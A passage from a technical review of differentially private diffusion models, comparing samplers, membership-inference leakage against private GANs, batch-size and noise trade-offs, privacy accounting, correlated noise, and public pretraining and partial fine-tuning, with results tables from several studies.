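To see why in a simplified case, suppose an earlier mistake has shifted x, and the network's estimate of the clean image stays fixed for a while. By the time the deterministic sampler has reduced the noise level to a tenth, the shift has also fallen to a tenth, so it is as large as before relative to the remaining noise. The stochastic sampler moves twice as far toward the estimate at each step, so it reduces the shift to about a hundredth. Fresh noise, which the network is trained to remove, takes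 the place of most of the old error.

The table compares three samplers on the same private MNIST models. Churn, another random sampler, raises the noise level slightly before each denoising step. Dockhorn and colleagues tuned its settings for the best FID.

| Sampler | Denoising steps | FID, ε = 0.2 | FID, ε = 1 | FID, ε = 10 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic DDIM | 50 | 120 | 50.4 | 10.9 | 94.9% |
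| Stochastic DDIM | 1,000 | 97.8 | 34.2 | 6.13 | 94.9% |
| Churn, tuned for FID | 1,000 | 61.9 | 23.4 | 5.01 | 93.4% |

The drop from 50.4 to 23.4 at ε = 1 overstates the effect of randomness, because Churn also has tuned settings and takes 20 times as many steps. Stochastic DDIM, which has no settings to tune, reaches 34.2, but it also takes 1,000 steps. Running deterministic DDIM for 1,000 steps would separate the effect of randomness from that of the extra steps.

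The tuned settings also give some support to the error-correction explanation. On MNIST, the best amount of added noise in Churn was four times as high at ε = 0.2 as at ε = 10, and the pattern was the same on Fashion-MNIST. Random sampling thus helps more when privacy noise has made the network less accurate.

Stochastic sampling does little to improve downstream accuracy, and tuning the sampler for FID can reduce it. At ε = 0.2, Churn tuned for FID gives 71.9% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for deterministic DDIM. Dockhorn and colleagues suggest that the FID-tuned settings make images look better but reduce the variety a classifier needs.

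Changing the sampler is post-processing. Like Bie and colleagues, though, Dockhorn and colleagues do not count the privacy budget used to choose the settings.

### Error bounds

The evidence for these remedies is mainly experimental. Huang and Tang's *Diffusion Generative Models meet Differential Privacy* (2025) gave the first error analysis of diffusion models trained with DP-SGD. They derive how fast DP-SGD approaches the best possible parameters, measured by mean squared distance, and use this rate to bound the diffusion model's error. Guaranteeing that training reaches the global optimum requires assumptions about the shape of the loss that a large denoising network may not satisfy.

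A separate question is how well any private method could do, however it trains. Gao, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Score Estimation with Applications to Score-Based Generative Models*, answer it for the score, the direction in which the probability of the data rises fastest, which is what a denoiser estimates in effect. For data with p dimensions and a score that changes smoothly, the best achievable squared error is, up to logarithmic factors, the larger of

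N^(−2/(p+4)) and (Nε)^(−2/(p+2)).

The first term applies even without privacy, and the second is the error added by privacy. Both shrink extremely slowly when p is large. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so halving the second term would require multiplying Nε by 2³⁹³. Private diffusion models trained on 60,000 images nevertheless generate good digits, so real images must have far more structure than these assumptions allow for.

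In the same paper, Gao and colleagues build a private diffusion model without DP-SGD. They make private estimates from the data once, then compute the score at every diffusion noise level from those estimates as post-processing. They tested the model on synthetic data and health-survey records, not on images.

### Leakage compared with GANs

Sebag and colleagues found that private diffusion models leak more than private GANs. They measured the leakage with membership inference, an attack used to infer whether a given image was in the training set.

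They split MNIST in half and trained the target models on one half, holding back some of its images as non-members. They trained 20 "shadow" models of each kind, whose members they knew, on the other half and used these to learn what a member's score looks like. For diffusion models, the score was the image's denoising loss, which tends to be lower for members, and for GANs it was the discriminator's output. The GANs followed the recipes of Bie and colleagues, with either a fixed or an adaptive number of discriminator steps, and the diffusion models followed DPDM with K = 32.

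The table gives the attack's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| ε | AUC, fixed GAN | AUC, adaptive GAN | AUC, diffusion | FID, fixed GAN | FID, adaptive GAN | FID, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.74 | – | 0.75 | 5.1 | – | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 39.7 | 18.6 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 101.8 | 34.1 | 30.2 |
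| 1 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 183.2 | 73.2 | 72.9 |

At ε = 1, the adaptive GAN and the diffusion model had almost the same FID, so image quality alone does not explain the diffusion model's higher AUC. The leaks were small, though. At ε = 1, the attack on the diffusion model was right 55% of the time, well below the 73% that the formal guarantee permits when members and non-members are equally common. An earlier attack in *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) was also weak against a diffusion model trained on faces with DP-SGD, identifying at most 15% of members while wrongly flagging 10% of non-members. That experiment did not include a GAN for comparison.

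The gap in the table may partly reflect differences between the attacks. Those on diffusion models used a particularly strong statistical test, while those on GANs used a different score and a trained classifier. The GAN attack also needs the discriminator, which a hospital would normally discard, so it does not measure what the released generator leaks. The study covers only MNIST and trains its diffusion models with batches of 128 images, far smaller than DPDM's 4,096. It also reports no spread for the attack scores, so differences of a few hundredths are hard to judge.

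Sebag and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They bound how much removing one training image can change a model's loss, and show that this limits how well an attack can do. The bound grows with the number of training steps and with how sharply the loss changes with the parameters. They argue that both are larger for diffusion models, mainly because the loss weights low noise levels very heavily. But a higher upper bound does not show that a model leaks more.

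The argument about weights is also doubtful. Sebag and colleagues apply λ(s), which grows roughly as 1/s² at low noise levels, to the error in the predicted noise, whereas Dockhorn and colleagues apply it to the error in the predicted image. The image error is s times the noise error, so its square contains a factor of s² that cancels the growth in λ(s). Low noise levels therefore do not have the outsized influence on DPDM's loss that the explanation depends on.

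## Larger batches and fewer training steps

Private diffusion models train on batches of thousands of images, whereas the standard non-private run on CIFAR-10 uses batches of 128. Large batches help even though the batch size B and the number of steps T cancel out of the formula for accumulated noise. The formula fails when the noise multiplier σ is small, and it describes only the noise of a whole run, not that of a single step.

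### The trade between B, T and σ

For a given dataset and privacy budget, choosing two of the three settings fixes the third. When each batch is a small part of the dataset, the privacy cost of one step is roughly proportional to

(B/N)² · (e^(1/σ²) − 1),

and the costs of the T steps add up. If σ is well above 1, the second factor is close to 1/σ², which gives the square-root rule of Abadi and colleagues. Doubling the batch then means doubling σ, so the noise in the averaged gradient, σC/B per parameter, stays the same. Below σ = 1, the exponential takes over. The second factor is 1.7 at σ = 1, 54 at σ = 0.5 and 517 at σ = 0.4, while 1/σ² is only 1, 4 and 6.25.

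The table gives the estimated σ required to train for 4,000 steps on the 60,000 MNIST images at ε = 10. The estimates are scaled from DPDM's published settings.

| Batch size B | Noise multiplier σ | Noise in the averaged gradient, relative to B = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| 1,024 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 4,096 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 16,384 | 9.1 | 0.95 |

Increasing the batch size B from 256 to 4,096 images cuts the noise in each step to a quarter. Quadrupling the batch again barely reduces the noise further, because the noise multiplier σ has to rise nearly as fast as B.

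A very small σ wastes privacy budget because random sampling no longer protects anyone. Sampling protects an image by leaving an attacker unsure whether it was in the batch, which only works if the noise can hide the image when it is there. In the GAN experiments of Bie and colleagues, lowering σ from 1 to 0.4 cut the number of steps from 450,000 to 360, whereas the square-root rule would have allowed 72,000. Relative to the signal, the noise accumulated over the 360 steps is about 14 times that of the run at σ = 1.

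### Three recipes for MNIST

The table compares that GAN with two diffusion models, all trained from scratch on MNIST at ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The noise figures are per parameter, relative to the largest possible signal. The GAN's figures are based on only the 128 real images in each batch, excluding the 128 generated ones.

| | GAN, Bie and colleagues | Diffusion, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues | DPDM |
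|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size B | 128 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Noise multiplier σ | 1 | 2.852 | 2.488 |
| Steps T | 450,000 | 4,000 | about 4,400 |
| Passes through the data | 960 | 273 | 300 |
| Noise in one step, σ/B | 0.0078 | 0.00070 | 0.00061 |
| Accumulated noise, σ/(B√T), in units of 1/100,000 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 0.92 |

The GAN and the diffusion model of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues accumulate nearly the same noise, although the noise in one step is 11 times as large for the GAN. Averaging the GAN's noise down to the level of one diffusion step would take about 126 GAN steps, and the GAN trains for about 112 times as many steps as the diffusion model.

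DPDM has 21% less accumulated noise than the GAN, almost exactly what the privacy-loss formula predicts for raising σ from 1 to 2.488. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used more noise than Dockhorn and colleagues needed for a slightly longer run with the same batch size and privacy budget. They may have calculated privacy loss for 50,000 training images instead of 60,000, perhaps because they held some out for validation. That would explain most of the difference, but this is a guess.

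Large batches remove a modest amount of noise in total. Their main benefit is that they make each step reliable enough to make progress. Many unreliable steps can in principle do the same, if the learning rate is so low that the network barely moves while the noise averages out. But the gradients change as the network moves, and a few large, noisy updates can cause changes that later steps have to undo. In a GAN, the gradients also change because the generator keeps changing. Bie and colleagues take extra discriminator steps for each generator step, which works much like a larger batch.

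Large batches also save computation overall, even though each step takes more. At a fixed σ and privacy budget, B√T is constant, so halving the batch requires four times as many steps and twice as many passes through the data. If the number of passes is fixed instead, a smaller batch lowers σ into the wasteful range.

### Evidence from classifiers

The use of large batches in private image generators came from work on private classifiers. The most influential study was *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022), which trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 without public data. It reached 81.4% accuracy, up from a previous best of 71.7% at about the same privacy budget.

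De and colleagues added one change at a time to a 40-layer network to find out where the gain came from. Raising the batch size from 256 to 4,096 lifted validation accuracy from 66.3% to 70.0%. Augmentation multiplicity, with 16 altered copies of each image, added 7.2 points. On a 16-layer network, with σ and the learning rate retuned for each batch size, accuracy kept improving as the batch grew from 256 to 16,384, by about 8 points in all. In non-private training with a fixed number of passes over the data, larger batches usually leave accuracy unchanged or lower it.

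They also varied σ at a batch size of 4,096 and found that the best value was about 3, which allowed roughly 2,500 steps. This agrees with the cost formula, by which the accumulated noise at σ = 3 is only about 3% above the lowest level any σ can reach. A higher σ makes every step noisier and barely reduces the accumulated noise. A lower σ makes each step less noisy but allows too few steps.

De and colleagues also found two limits to increasing the batch size. The best learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size at first and then stopped rising, and beyond a certain size larger batches needed more passes through the data. The gap between training and validation accuracy also widened with the batch size, from 1.6 to 3.4 points in the 40-layer network. A wider gap can mean that the network reveals more about its training images, even with the same formal guarantee. They checked this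 with membership inference attacks and found that the gaps stayed within the theoretical limits.

### Diffusion models trained in 200 steps

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues applied this advice to diffusion models. They describe an implementation that handles batches of up to 32,768 images, although the largest batch in their published settings is 16,384. They used that size for CIFAR-10 and the Camelyon tissue scans, with only 200 private steps on each dataset.

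The Camelyon training set has 302,436 images, so the model sees each one about 11 times in 200 steps. By a rough calculation, ε = 10 then requires a σ a little below 1, and the noise in one step is about half as long as the largest possible signal. That ratio is 6.2 for the same network at the MNIST recipe's settings. On CIFAR-10, which has a sixth as many images, the same 200 steps need a σ of about 2.5, and the ratio is about 1.4.

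For stricter budgets, they reduced the number of steps in proportion to ε. If the 200 steps were for ε = 10, the model at ε = 1 trained for only 20. With a tenth of the steps, σ has to grow only about threefold instead of about tenfold, which keeps individual steps usable. De and colleagues had found the same proportional rule for classifiers.

Both models could learn from so few steps only because they had already been pretrained on ImageNet for 200,000 steps. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues say they confirmed that large batches help image generation, but they give no scores for different batch sizes, so it is unclear how much of their improvement comes from batch size rather than pretraining. In later tests of PrivImage in the DPImageBench benchmark, increasing the batch size from 4,096 to 16,384 images made little difference for most networks.

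### Scaling laws for private training

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of these trade-offs, though it concerns text. It focuses on the noise-batch ratio, σ/B, where σ is the noise multiplier and B is the batch size. This ratio is the noise in the averaged gradient when the clipping norm is 1. σ determines privacy, but the ratio is a better guide to how well a model learns.

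McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, which learn to fill in missing words. They trained with 18 different noise-batch ratios and also without noise, always in batches of 1,024 texts. They then fitted the loss as a function of model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio. Privacy accounting gave them the ratio for any combination of batch size, dataset size and ε, so they could predict results for batches far larger than 1,024. They assumed that a larger batch helps only by lowering the noise-batch ratio, and they expect this to understate its benefit.

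Their results differ sharply from those for ordinary training:

- With 10²² arithmetic operations to spend, the best private model has about 10⁸ parameters, and the best non-private one about 10¹⁰.
- More computing stops helping at some point. With 100 million people in the dataset and ε = 1, there is little to gain beyond about 10²⁰ operations.
- A larger ε favours a somewhat larger model, a smaller batch and more steps. Keeping one configuration for every ε, as most papers do, loses a significant amount of quality.

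One comparison used the same amount of computation to train three configurations on data from 10 million people. The largest model had 335 million parameters and trained for 7,500 steps with batches of 1,295, close to what non-private scaling laws recommend. It performed very badly at most privacy levels. A well-chosen configuration matched the best of the three with a fifth of the computation.

The privacy accounting carries over to images most directly because it does not depend on the type of data. McKenna and colleagues computed how much the noise-batch ratio falls when ε, the batch size or the dataset size doubles, with the number of steps fixed. Each change alone brings diminishing returns. Extra data or a larger ε hardly reduces the ratio when the batch is small, and a larger batch hardly reduces it when the dataset is small. Increasing the batch size together with either ε or the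 dataset size continues to lower the ratio.

They also cite a rule that larger batches stop helping above a threshold that grows roughly as N√(ε/T). Taken literally, the formula puts this threshold at about 3,000 images for the MNIST diffusion recipe, which uses batches of 4,096, and about 11,000 for CIFAR-10, where Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used 16,384. For Camelyon the threshold is about 68,000, so that run could still have benefited from a larger batch. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the rule describes how the threshold scales, not its exact value.

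The recommended model sizes are less likely to apply to image generators. They come from the loss curves of language models that trained for less than one pass over their data, whereas DPDM makes 300 passes over MNIST. The DPDM paper also favors small networks, but the benchmark found no clear advantage for them after pretraining, and McKenna and colleagues leave fine-tuning to future work.

### Memory, small datasets and too few steps

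Storing a separate gradient for every image in a large batch soon becomes impossible. For a batch of 16,384 images and a model with 80.4 million parameters, the gradients would fill about 5 terabytes at four bytes per number. Virtual batching avoids this by processing the batch in small groups, adding each group's clipped gradients to a running sum, and adding the noise once at the end. The result and the privacy guarantee are the same as when the whole batch is processed at once, so a larger batch takes more time instead of more memory. Ghost clipping also needs less memory, but Dockhorn and colleagues noted that few software libraries offered it at the time.

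Without such techniques, memory limits the batch size. Dockhorn and colleagues used 4,096 images for MNIST but only 2,048 for CelebA, solely to fit the batch on their graphics cards. For CelebA at ε = 10, they used σ = 1.3. By the cost formula, doubling the batch with the same number of passes through the data would have reduced the noise in each step by about a third, but the accumulated noise by only about 7%.

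Classifiers can use much larger batches than generators. De and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet with batches of 262,144 images, because they trained only the last layer and could compute that layer's inputs once and save them. A diffusion model that trains all its layers has to process every image again at every step, usually in many noisy copies.

Larger batches cannot make up for a small dataset. The batch cannot be larger than the dataset, and using every image at every step already gives the lowest accumulated noise that the privacy budget permits. That minimum is inversely proportional to the dataset size N, so a hospital with 2,000 scans would face about 30 times as much accumulated noise per parameter as MNIST training does, however it chose B, T and σ.

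Short training runs also favour models that learn quickly, even when other models could eventually learn more. At ε = 1, the networks of De and colleagues reached 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while an earlier linear classifier on hand-designed image features reached 60.3%. De and colleagues think the linear classifier did better because it needs few updates. Their networks did better at ε = 3 and above. A generator trained from scratch has more to learn than either classifier, and no equally simple model can replace it.

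### Tighter accounting

Better privacy accounting allows less noise without changing the training method. The algorithm determines DP-SGD's real privacy loss, and accounting only puts an upper bound on it. If the bound is loose, the noise multiplier σ is higher than it has to be.

DPDM and the GANs of Bie and colleagues both used Rényi accounting, a successor to the moments accountant. Its final conversion to (ε, δ) overestimates ε. Newer methods calculate the distribution of the privacy loss numerically, to almost any precision. When Bie and colleagues applied one to their finished runs, an ε of 10 fell to 9.32 and an ε of 1 fell to 0.912.

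Using that slack to lower σ would cut the noise by roughly 7 to 9%. This would not reduce image quality, and Dockhorn and colleagues suggest that it might improve DPDM. The gain is small compared with that from the moments accountant, which cut ε more than sevenfold in an example from Abadi and colleagues. Since numerical accounting is nearly exact, a better analysis of the same algorithm could bring little further improvement.

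### Noise correlated across steps

Changing the noise itself may help more. DP-SGD draws new, independent noise at every step, but the parameters depend on the running sum of all the noisy gradients so far. If each step subtracts part of the noise that earlier steps added, much of the noise in that sum cancels.

Suppose step t adds the noise z_t − 0.9·z_(t−1), where the z's are independent Gaussian vectors. After 1,000 steps, the total noise contains the last z in full but only a tenth of each earlier one. Correlating the noise this way weakens the privacy protection, because an attacker can combine several steps to remove some of the noise. If each image takes part in only one step, the z's have to be 2.3 times as large to restore the protection. The total noise is still about a quarter of what independent noise would give, although the noise in each step is three times as large. Large batches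 instead make each step much less noisy but barely change the total.

The general method is called matrix factorisation. Let G be a matrix whose rows are the summed clipped gradients of all the steps, and W the matrix that turns them into running sums. The designer writes W as PQ, and training uses G + Q⁻¹Z in place of G, where Z is independent Gaussian noise. The running sums are then WG + PZ. The aim is to keep PZ small without letting one image change QG too much, because that change determines how large Z must be. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023) explains the privacy guarantee by treating the whole run as one use of the Gaussian mechanism on QG, followed by post-processing. *Scaling up the Banded Matrix Factorization Mechanism for Differentially Private ML* (2024) points out that the method is ordinary DP-SGD when Q is the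 identity matrix. The paper uses banded matrices, which limit how many neighbouring steps share noise, and combines them with randomly sampled batches.

According to *Efficient and Near-Optimal Noise Generation for Streaming Differential Privacy* (2024), all the next-word prediction models in Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, are trained with DP-FTRL, an algorithm that adds correlated noise. Although DP-FTRL does not need random sampling for its privacy guarantee, *Gradient Descent with Linearly Correlated Noise* (2023) describes it as competitive with DP-SGD or better.

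The main obstacle has been memory. Each noise vector is as large as the network, and an early version of the method stored one for every step. That would take about 31 gigabytes for DPDM's MNIST run and about 64 gigabytes for the 200-step run with 80.4 million parameters. The 2024 streaming method usually needs at most four to six times as much memory as DP-SGD. *DP-λCGD* (2026) needs essentially no more memory than DP-SGD and still gives better results than independent noise. It also confirms earlier findings that the best correlation pattern depends on the task and the loss, so one that works for text may not suit images.

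It is unclear whether anyone has tested correlated noise on an image generator. Ponomareva and colleagues name DP-FTRL alongside DP-SGD as a standard algorithm for private training, but none of the twelve methods in DPImageBench uses it. The gain may be smaller for images. In the example above, the advantage disappears if every step uses every image, and DPDM uses each MNIST image about once every 15 steps. More of the noise can cancel in long runs with small batches, like those of the private GANs, than in a 200-step diffusion run that uses each CIFAR-10 image in about a third of its steps.

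## Public pretraining and training fewer parameters

The diffusion models of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues could learn from 200 noisy steps because they had already learned to generate photographs from ImageNet. Pretraining on public data uses no privacy budget, since the guarantee covers only the private images. It can reduce how much the network has to learn from noisy gradients. Because much of the network already works, the designer can also freeze most of it and train only a small part, which shortens the noise vector. The evidence for the first benefit is much stronger than for the second.

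### A better starting point

For convex problems, Li and colleagues' bound on the error of private training is proportional to the distance between the starting parameters and the best ones, so halving that distance halves the bound. Training an image generator is not a convex problem, but the same reasoning suggests that starting closer to the best parameters should help there too.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues pretrained a network of 80.4 million parameters on ImageNet images shrunk to 32×32 pixels. After private fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, its FID was 9.8, while the previous best was 26.8. The previous best method also used ImageNet, so the improvement does not measure the value of pretraining. DPDM, which used no public data, had an FID of 97.7, but its network was about 45 times smaller.

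Their best downstream accuracy on CIFAR-10, 88.0%, came from combining five classifiers. A single classifier trained from scratch reached 72.9% with 50,000 synthetic images and 86.0% with a million. The earlier best was 51.0%, but with a weaker classifier, and the choice of classifier greatly affects accuracy. In *DP-LDMs* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2023), images from one private generator gave 65.3% with the weaker classifier and 78.6% with the stronger one.

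Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested whether their generator, pretrained on ImageNet, kept producing ImageNet pictures after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. They trained a classifier that told the two datasets apart with 98% accuracy. It labelled 92% of the synthetic images as CIFAR-10, so fine-tuning had moved the model towards the private data.

DPImageBench offers a cleaner test of pretraining because it compares PDP-Diffusion with DPDM, which is the same method without pretraining. Gong and colleagues ran both with the same network, learning rate, batch size and number of private steps. The table shows their results at ε = 10.

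| Dataset | FID, from scratch | FID, pretrained | Accuracy, from scratch | Accuracy, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.4 | 3.8 | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 17.1 | 6.2 | 85.6% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 110.1 | 18.4 | 36.8% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 130.2 | 19.9 | 6.4% | 17.3% |
| EuroSAT | 168.8 | 24.2 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| CelebA | 28.8 | 8.1 | 91.8% | 94.0% |
| Camelyon | 29.2 | 6.1 | 79.5% | 84.8% |

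Pretraining improved FID on every dataset, but it raised accuracy by more than six points only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose photographs of objects and animals resemble ImageNet. On EuroSAT's satellite images, FID fell to a seventh of its value without pretraining, while accuracy rose by only one point. FID may overstate the quality of these models' images, because both the generator and the Inception network used to compute FID were trained on ImageNet.

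On some datasets, pretraining helps more when the privacy budget is smaller. At ε = 1, it raised accuracy from 74.5% to 89.4% on CelebA and from 28.9% to 59.3% on CIFAR-10, but accuracy on EuroSAT fell slightly, from 48.8% to 46.6%.

Pretraining also takes a lot of computation. In the benchmark, about 200,000 steps took 32 hours, compared with 20.5 hours for private fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Most of this pretraining was unnecessary for MNIST, where accuracy was 97.4% after either 25,000 or 200,000 steps. The shorter run produced better images according to Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD), a score that also penalises copying.

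### Choosing public images that resemble the private ones

ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and most have little to do with any particular private dataset. PrivImage therefore pretrains only on the categories most similar to the private images.

1. Train a classifier on the public images and their labels.
2. Use it to predict which public categories each private image resembles.
3. Count the predictions for each category and add Gaussian noise to the counts.
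4. Pretrain the generator on public images from the categories with the highest noisy counts.
5. Fine-tune it on the private images with DP-SGD.

The third step uses some of the privacy budget, but a category that resembles thousands of private images will stand out even with substantial noise.

Gong and colleagues tested the selection on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10 by pretraining PDP-Diffusion on different parts of ImageNet. Lower FLD is better.

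| Public categories used for pretraining | Accuracy | FLD |
|---|---|---|
| 50 matched | 78.9% | 4.7 |
| 50 matched and 50 random | 73.7% | 6.1 |
| All 1,000 | 70.1% | 7.2 |
| 100 random | 59.5% | 9.3 |
| 50 random | 53.8% | 10.7 |

The 50 matched categories gave better results than all of ImageNet, which has 20 times as many categories. If the categories do not match, using more of them works better.

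Better labels may explain part of this gain. The benchmark pretrains generators that take a class label as input, so each public image needs one of the private dataset's labels. PrivImage assigns labels by resemblance, so a public photograph of a terrier might get the label "dog", while the other methods assign labels at random. When Gong and colleagues pretrained PrivImage without labels, its accuracy fell by 34.4 points.

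Selection helps less when the public data contains nothing similar. On Camelyon, PrivImage's FID was 10.1, worse than the 6.1 that PDP-Diffusion got with all of ImageNet. On CelebA faces, PrivImage was slightly worse at 32×32 (11.3 compared with 8.1) but far better at 64×64 (23.6 compared with 91.7).

Liu and colleagues similarly had to choose a whole public dataset for pretraining an MNIST generator. They considered handwritten letters (EMNIST), Japanese characters (KMNIST) and photographed house numbers (SVHN), and measured each dataset's distance from MNIST with a private version of FID, which adds noise to the mean and covariance of the private images' features. At ε = 10, EMNIST was closest. At ε = 1, the three scores were almost identical, between 8.9 and 9.1, because noise dominated them.

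Comparing only the means solved that problem and ranked the letters first even at ε = 0.1. The mean of the usual Inception features has 2,048 entries, while their covariance has about two million distinct ones, so the noise vector added to the covariance is far longer. The top-ranked letters also gave the best results after fine-tuning at ε = 10. Classifiers trained on the synthetic digits reached 97.4% accuracy with letters as the public data, 96.3% with Japanese characters and 94.3% with house numbers.

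RPGen (2026) pretrains the model to be robust to noise in its parameters. If a model's images change little when its parameters shift, the same DP-SGD noise should lower image quality less. RPGen doesn't reduce the noise, so in principle it could work alongside methods that do.

### Training only part of the network

The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters, so training a tenth of the network reduces the noise to about a third of its length at the same σ, C and B. The gradient usually gets shorter too, since it has fewer entries, but a smaller clipping norm can compensate for that. The main drawback is that the network can change only in the ways the trained parameters allow.

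DP-LDM, the method of Liu and colleagues, fine-tunes only the attention modules of a latent diffusion model and the part that processes class labels. Attention modules let the model process each region of an image using information from other regions, or from the image's label or text description. Their main weights are the query, key and value matrices and an output projection. Liu and colleagues reason that attention determines which features matter in a given context, so adjusting it can adapt the model to new images without changing the features themselves.

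DP-LoRA, which Tsai, Li and colleagues introduced in *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, trains even fewer numbers. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models cheaply. LoRA freezes an m-by-h weight matrix W and replaces it with

W + UV,

where U is an m-by-r matrix, V is an r-by-h matrix, and the rank r is small. Only U and V are trained. For a 512-by-512 matrix and r = 16, that means 16,384 numbers instead of 262,144, so the noise vector is a quarter as long.

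The table compares three methods at ε = 10. The fifth column gives the length of the noise vector relative to its length if every parameter of the same network were trained with the same σ, C and B.

| Method | Dataset | Trained parameters | All parameters | Relative noise length | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghalebikesabi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 80.4 million | 80.4 million | 1 | 9.8 |
| DP-LDM | CIFAR-10 | 10.2 million | 90.8 million | 0.34 | 8.4 |
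| DP-LDM | CelebA, 64×64 | 8.0 million | 72.2 million | 0.33 | 14.3 |
| DP-LoRA | CelebA, 64×64 | 0.48 million | 120 million | 0.06 | 8.4 |

Of the two partial methods, DP-LoRA trains fewer parameters, about one-seventeenth as many as DP-LDM on CelebA. Tsai and colleagues describe a larger difference there, a factor of 150, because they list the sizes of DP-LDM's networks in pretraining as its trained parameters (72 million on CelebA and 90 million on CIFAR-10).

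Both methods can also produce much larger images than the benchmark's small networks can. On 256×256 celebrity faces, DP-LDM had an FID of 19.0 at ε = 10 and 25.6 at ε = 1, and DP-LoRA had 17.2 and 20.0. Tsai and colleagues noticed that the female faces looked much better than the male ones at every privacy level, and attributed this to the dataset having more women. That fits the expectation that private training hurts smaller groups more, but they did not compare these results with those of a model trained without noise.

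Partial training also saves computation. Fine-tuning DP-LDM on CIFAR-10 took 15 hours on one graphics card, whereas Liu and colleagues cite an estimate of 1,250 hours on a faster card for the method of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues.

Training too few parameters limits image quality even when the noise does little harm. Tsai and colleagues also tried textual inversion, which freezes Stable Diffusion and learns only a representation for a new word in the prompt. On 512×512 faces, the FID was 48.9 at ε = 10 and 41.1 without privacy. Most of the error was present even without noise, because a single word cannot describe the variety in thousands of faces.

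### Is the shorter noise vector the reason?

The methods in that table differ in network, pretraining and batch size, among other things, so it is impossible to tell from their scores whether training fewer parameters helps. In the benchmark, Gong and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing PDP-Diffusion's standard diffusion network with and without DP-LDM's rule of training only the attention modules and label input. They used the same pretraining, learning rate, batch size and number of steps for both.

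| Dataset | FID at ε = 10, full training | FID at ε = 10, partial training | Accuracy at ε = 1, full training | Accuracy at ε = 1, partial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.8 | 18.7 | 94.5% | 78.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.2 | 20.1 | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.4 | 19.8 | 59.3% | 63.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| EuroSAT | 24.2 | 29.7 | 46.6% | 48.1% |
| CelebA | 8.1 | 24.1 | 89.4% | 84.4% |
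| Camelyon | 6.1 | 15.3 | 85.2% | 84.0% |

At ε = 10, partial training gave a clearly worse FID on five of the seven datasets, tripling it on CelebA, and about the same FID on the two CIFAR sets. At ε = 1, it gave higher accuracy on the three smallest datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EuroSAT, though the gains on the last two are small and could be chance. This pattern makes sense if partial training helps only when the noise is heavy and the public images are already similar to the private ones. A network pretrained on photographs needs to change a lot to draw digits, and training only the attention modules may not change it enough.

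The test may still be unfair to partial training. The standard network has attention at only one resolution, while DP-LDM's own networks have it at several, so the benchmark trained a smaller part of the network. Both versions also used the same learning rate, which may suit full training better. The comparison shows that freezing most of a network can do more harm than the noise it avoids, but it doesn't show that DP-LDM's own networks would improve with full training.

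Liu and colleagues varied how many of the 16 attention modules in their CIFAR-10 network they trained. Training all of them gave an FID of 25.8 at ε = 10, and training only the last eight gave 8.4. The improvement may not come from training fewer parameters alone, because the run with all 16 used batches of 1,000 images and the other used 2,000, with a different clipping norm. Training only the last four modules, with exactly the same settings as the run with eight, reduced the trained parameters from 10.2 million to 4 million but worsened the FID to 12.3.

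Liu and colleagues also trained other parts of the network separately. Training only the residual blocks, which contain most of the convolutional layers, gave an FID of 105.5. They suggest that this damages the features learned in pretraining. However, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained their whole network, including the residual blocks, and reached an FID of 9.8, so residual blocks can evidently learn under DP-SGD, at least when the rest of the network is trained too.

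LoRA reduces the parameter count much further, but on 64×64 faces at ε = 10, Liu and colleagues found that it did slightly worse than training the attention modules in full.

| What is trained | Trained parameters | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Attention modules in full | 8.0 million | 14.3 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3 million | 16.0 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.16 million | 17.0 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.02 million | 22.6 |

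The paper gives 16,000 parameters for rank 8, but its figures for the other ranks imply 160,000. At rank 1 the noise vector is a twentieth as long as with full attention training, but the images are still worse. Full attention training also gave better images at ε = 1. Liu and colleagues think their large batches of 8,192 images had already reduced the noise so much that training fewer parameters could help little.

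Tsai and colleagues reached the opposite result with DP-LoRA, which had an FID of 8.4 on the same faces, far better than DP-LDM's 14.3. But DP-LoRA also averages each image's loss over four draws of diffusion noise, as DPDM does, and applies LoRA to the output projections as well as the query, key and value matrices. Its FID was 12.3 with a single draw and 11.2 without LoRA on the output projections. If the two effects simply add up, removing both would give about 15, slightly worse than DP-LDM and close to what Liu and colleagues found for LoRA. The low rank itself may therefore contribute nothing to DP-LoRA's advantage.

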